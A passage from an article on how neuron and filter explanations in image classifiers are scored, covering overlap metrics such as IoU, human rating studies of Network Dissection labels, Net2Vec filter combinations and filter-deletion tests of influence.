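| The correct 800 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of them removed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Another 800 added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

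Recall doesn't change when the head's label is too small, and precision gets worse only when the label loses pixels, so neither detects both kinds of damage. (The paper swaps these two names because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activation.) Accuracy falls only a little in both cases, and hardly at all for small parts. With an eye of 20 pixels, removing half the labels lowers it by 0.001. IoU falls by half in both tests, whatever the part's size.

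The experiments covered neurons in vision and language models, and a formula passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of them in each test. It also had to pass with simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Five formulas passed:

- IoU, which fell for 93.6% of real neurons with labels missing and 99.8% with extra labels
- F1, another name for Dice
- Pearson correlation between activations and labels
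- cosine similarity, which is like correlation but without first subtracting the averages
- AUPRC, the area under a curve of precision against recall

Precision (recall in the paper's terms) failed because its score did not fall for any neuron when the labels doubled. AUC, a common measure of how well activations separate images with a concept from images without it, also failed. Most failures occurred because concepts are rare. The formulas that failed could usually detect the altered labels when a concept appeared in more than a tenth of the inputs, but not when it appeared in very few.

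The researchers stress that passing the tests doesn't make a formula good. In a second comparison, they used neurons whose concepts they already knew, mostly in final layers, and checked whether each formula gave the correct descriptions higher scores than the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. IoU probably does worse because it reduces activations to a yes or no, and one threshold rarely suits every neuron. Cosine similarity has a weakness too, because adding a constant to a neuron's activations changes its score. Filters in hidden layers may behave differently from final-layer neurons, so the exact order matters less than the failures in the first two tests.

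Not every score built on IoU does as well in these tests. The filter in the table still has an IoU of 0.5 after either change, above Zhang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.2, so its part interpretability would stay at 1 in both tests. That score would fall only if the labels shrank to a fifth of the head or grew to five times its size. Inconsistency would pass one test, rising from 0 to 0.69 if half of the head's pixels became background, but it would fail the other because a mask that lies wholly on the head keeps its perfect 0 however much the head's label grows. PIP-Net purity has a similar weakness because it counts only how many of the strongest patches contain a landmark. Researchers could avoid these problems by reporting average IoU alongside the other scores, although average IoU would still penalise filters for small parts.

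No one appears to have repeated the two tests in 2026. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds on the same framework to work out when a neuron's label can be trusted. Its simulations vary the number of test images, the frequency of the concept and the formula used to measure the match, so the choice of formula is only one of several sources of error.

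Some newer work still uses formulas that failed. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which introduces a neuron-labelling method, reports AUC together with two other scores, one based on generated images of the concept. This practice is partly defensible because, when researchers compare generated images of a concept with ordinary photographs, some of the photographs will also contain the concept without being labelled for it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* notes that a formula unaffected by missing labels is useful here, but advises against relying on it alone.

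### What people see in the same filters

Zhou and colleagues asked people to check Network Dissection's labels. Raters saw 15 images with a filter's strongest patches highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had described the same filters earlier, and the raters didn't know which were which. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the table shows the average share of yes votes.

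| Type of label | Filters | Descriptions written by people | Network Dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Objects | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scenes | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Textures | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| All types, including colours and materials | 194 | 91% | 71% |

Raters accepted most of the part labels, though 16 filters are too few for a precise figure. They rejected most of the texture labels. People described one filter from an earlier layer as detecting windows, while Network Dissection matched it with a chequered texture. Both descriptions could fit the same patches, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the label is wrong. The comparison also leaves out the layer's other 62 filters, for which people had found no valid description.

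Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared human judgements with the part-box test more directly, and the two methods often disagreed. To favour the filters in the box test, they cropped the images to the object and used images on which the network had trained. They also trained a correction that turned each activation peak into a box sized and positioned for a given part. A box was correct if its IoU with an annotated part was at least 0.4. The score for each part was average precision, which is high when the filters find most examples of the part with few false alarms. The correction raised the average score of the best single filters from 6.1% to 19.0%.

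In this box test, the network detected the 34 of 105 parts mentioned earlier, using the best combination of filters for each part. In the human test, annotators accepted a filter if at least seven of its ten strongest images of an object class showed the same thing, and they found filters for 59 parts. The two tests agreed on 60 parts, 24 that both found and 36 that neither did. Only the annotators found another 35, and only the box test found the remaining 10.

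Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the 35 to the leniency of the human test. A filter needs to find the part in only seven of its ten best images, while the box test covers every example in the dataset and counts false alarms. When they ignored false alarms and required only that the filters find more than half of a part's examples, 71 parts passed instead of 34. Many filters therefore find the part they seem to represent but also fire elsewhere, which would not show in the top ten images.

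For most of the 10 parts that only the box test found, the disagreement was about naming. Four were animal torsos, where people preferred narrower names such as "belly" and "back". Another four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are viewpoints rather than parts. People also named 29 parts that the dataset doesn't label. A filter's IoU can therefore be too low because the dataset's annotators drew the part differently, while people can overrate the filter because they see only its best images. People also disagree with one another. When both annotators judged the same object class, they chose the same type of answer only 79% of the time.

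Showing raters only the images that activate a filter most strongly can't reveal whether a description is too general, which is the same flaw that the extra-labels test exposed. A rater who sees ten birds' heads will agree that they are "heads" and also that they are "parts of animals". Raters must also see images that fit the description but don't activate the filter.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had raters judge images across the whole range of activations and calculated the correlation between the activations and the raters' answers. This is hard to do cheaply. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a random sample of 90 has only about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, so a single rater who labelled the whole set would wrongly mark about 6,500 images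 as showing the concept, compared with the 50 that do. The researchers therefore showed raters more of the images that activated the neuron and probably contained the concept, and corrected for this when calculating the correlation. They also combined the ratings with another model's estimates. These steps cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

One study tested five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons in each of two vision models. The best method's descriptions correlated with the activations at only 0.19 on average, so they accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Rating errors lower this figure, and yes-or-no ratings can't capture how strongly a neuron responds. Still, it is a much weaker result than the 71% approval that Network Dissection's labels received from people who saw only the image patches that activated each neuron most strongly.

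### Parts spread over several filters

All of these tests match each concept to a single filter, but a network may use several filters to represent one. One filter might respond to heads seen from the front and another to heads in profile. If half of the photographs show each view, neither filter could detect the head in more than half of them, although together they would detect it in all of them.

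In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared combinations of filters with single filters on 682 concepts. For each concept, they trained one weight per filter on images with pixel labels. A pixel belongs to the combined mask if the weights of the filters active there add up to more than zero. They chose the best single filter for each concept on the same training images, then tested both methods on new images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the combination matched or beat the single filter for 75.7% of concepts, and in the first layer for 91.6%. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few examples, where the weights fitted the training images too closely, and objects that filled less than 1% of the image.

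Performance for parts was best with about 8 of the layer's 256 filters and then fell, probably because a larger set of weights was harder to train. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern. The best single filter for cows' heads had an average precision of 24.6%, below the 30% they required, but a combination of 34 filters reached 41.7%. For people's heads, one filter did as well as any combination, at 58.2%. Choosing the filters with the highest individual scores didn't help on average, because they tended to detect the same view of the part. The best combinations included many filters with lower scores that found examples the others missed.

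A low score for every filter in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent a part. The scores may also be low because of the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi found that the best single filter had an IoU of 0 with its concept in many images, often because none of its activations in those images reached the top 0.5%.

Filters can also contribute to several concepts. One AlexNet filter responded to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, so it would match any one animal poorly even if it were a good torso filter. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2019) describes a bird classifier in which a filter might respond to both blue heads and black heads. That filter alone doesn't show which colour the head is, but if a second filter that responds only to blue heads is inactive, the head is more likely to be black.

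These results are compatible with the rotation test because that test compared single filters with random mixtures, while Net2Vec fits a mixture to each concept. A fitted mixture can undo a rotation: if a weighted sum of activations detects heads before the rotation, the sum with rotated weights detects them equally well afterwards, even though few of the new filters match anything on their own.

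This flexibility also limits what a good combination shows, because researchers fit the weights to labelled images rather than taking them from the network. A combination that finds heads is evidence that later layers could use these filters to locate the head, but it isn't evidence that they actually do so.

### Whether the network uses the part

Like a learned concept, a single filter can match a part closely and still have little influence on the network's answers, because overlap doesn't measure how later layers use the filter's activations.

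Researchers can measure this influence by deleting filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one filter's feature map to zero, ran the images of an object class through the network again and measured the average fall in the score for that class. They counted a filter as influential if the fall was more than twice the standard deviation across all 256 filters in the layer. On average, only 9 filters were influential for any one class.

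Deleting those 9 filters together lowered the average class score from 69.2 to 20.6. Deleting all the others, about 247 filters, lowered it only to 40.4. The others matter collectively, even though deleting any one of them makes little difference. Deleting filters one at a time can miss this. If two filters both detect heads and either is enough for classification, deleting just one has no effect, so both look unimportant.

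Part filters were much more likely to be influential than filters in the layer as a whole. About 4 of the 18 part filters per class were influential, or roughly one in five, compared with one in 28 of all filters. Still, most part filters had little effect when deleted alone. Of the influential filters, 18% responded to nothing that the annotators recognised.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed parts instead of filters, blacking out each annotated part in turn and measuring the fall in the class score. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows mattered most for buses, perhaps because buses' wheels are often hidden in the photographs. The parts that mattered most also tended to be those that filters detected best. This suggests that networks develop filters for the parts that are useful, but part size may partly explain this link, because blacking out a large part removes more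 of the image and large parts are easier for filters to match. Blacking out a part also leaves its outline, which the network may still recognise.

Supporters of overlap scores can reply that nobody designed them to measure influence. Zhou and colleagues state that their method measures how well single units match human concepts, not how useful the layer is for classification, and their rotation test shows that one can change without the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* similarly distinguishes describing which inputs activate a unit from describing how the unit's activation changes the output. It covers only the first but calls both equally important, and suggests that a unit may need a different description for each.

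This defence of the scores is fair, but it limits their use. Researchers can use overlap to tell whether a layer contains a head filter, subject to the measure's other problems. To find out why a network classified a photograph as a bird, they also need to delete the filter or alter the head in the photograph, then check whether the classification changes.
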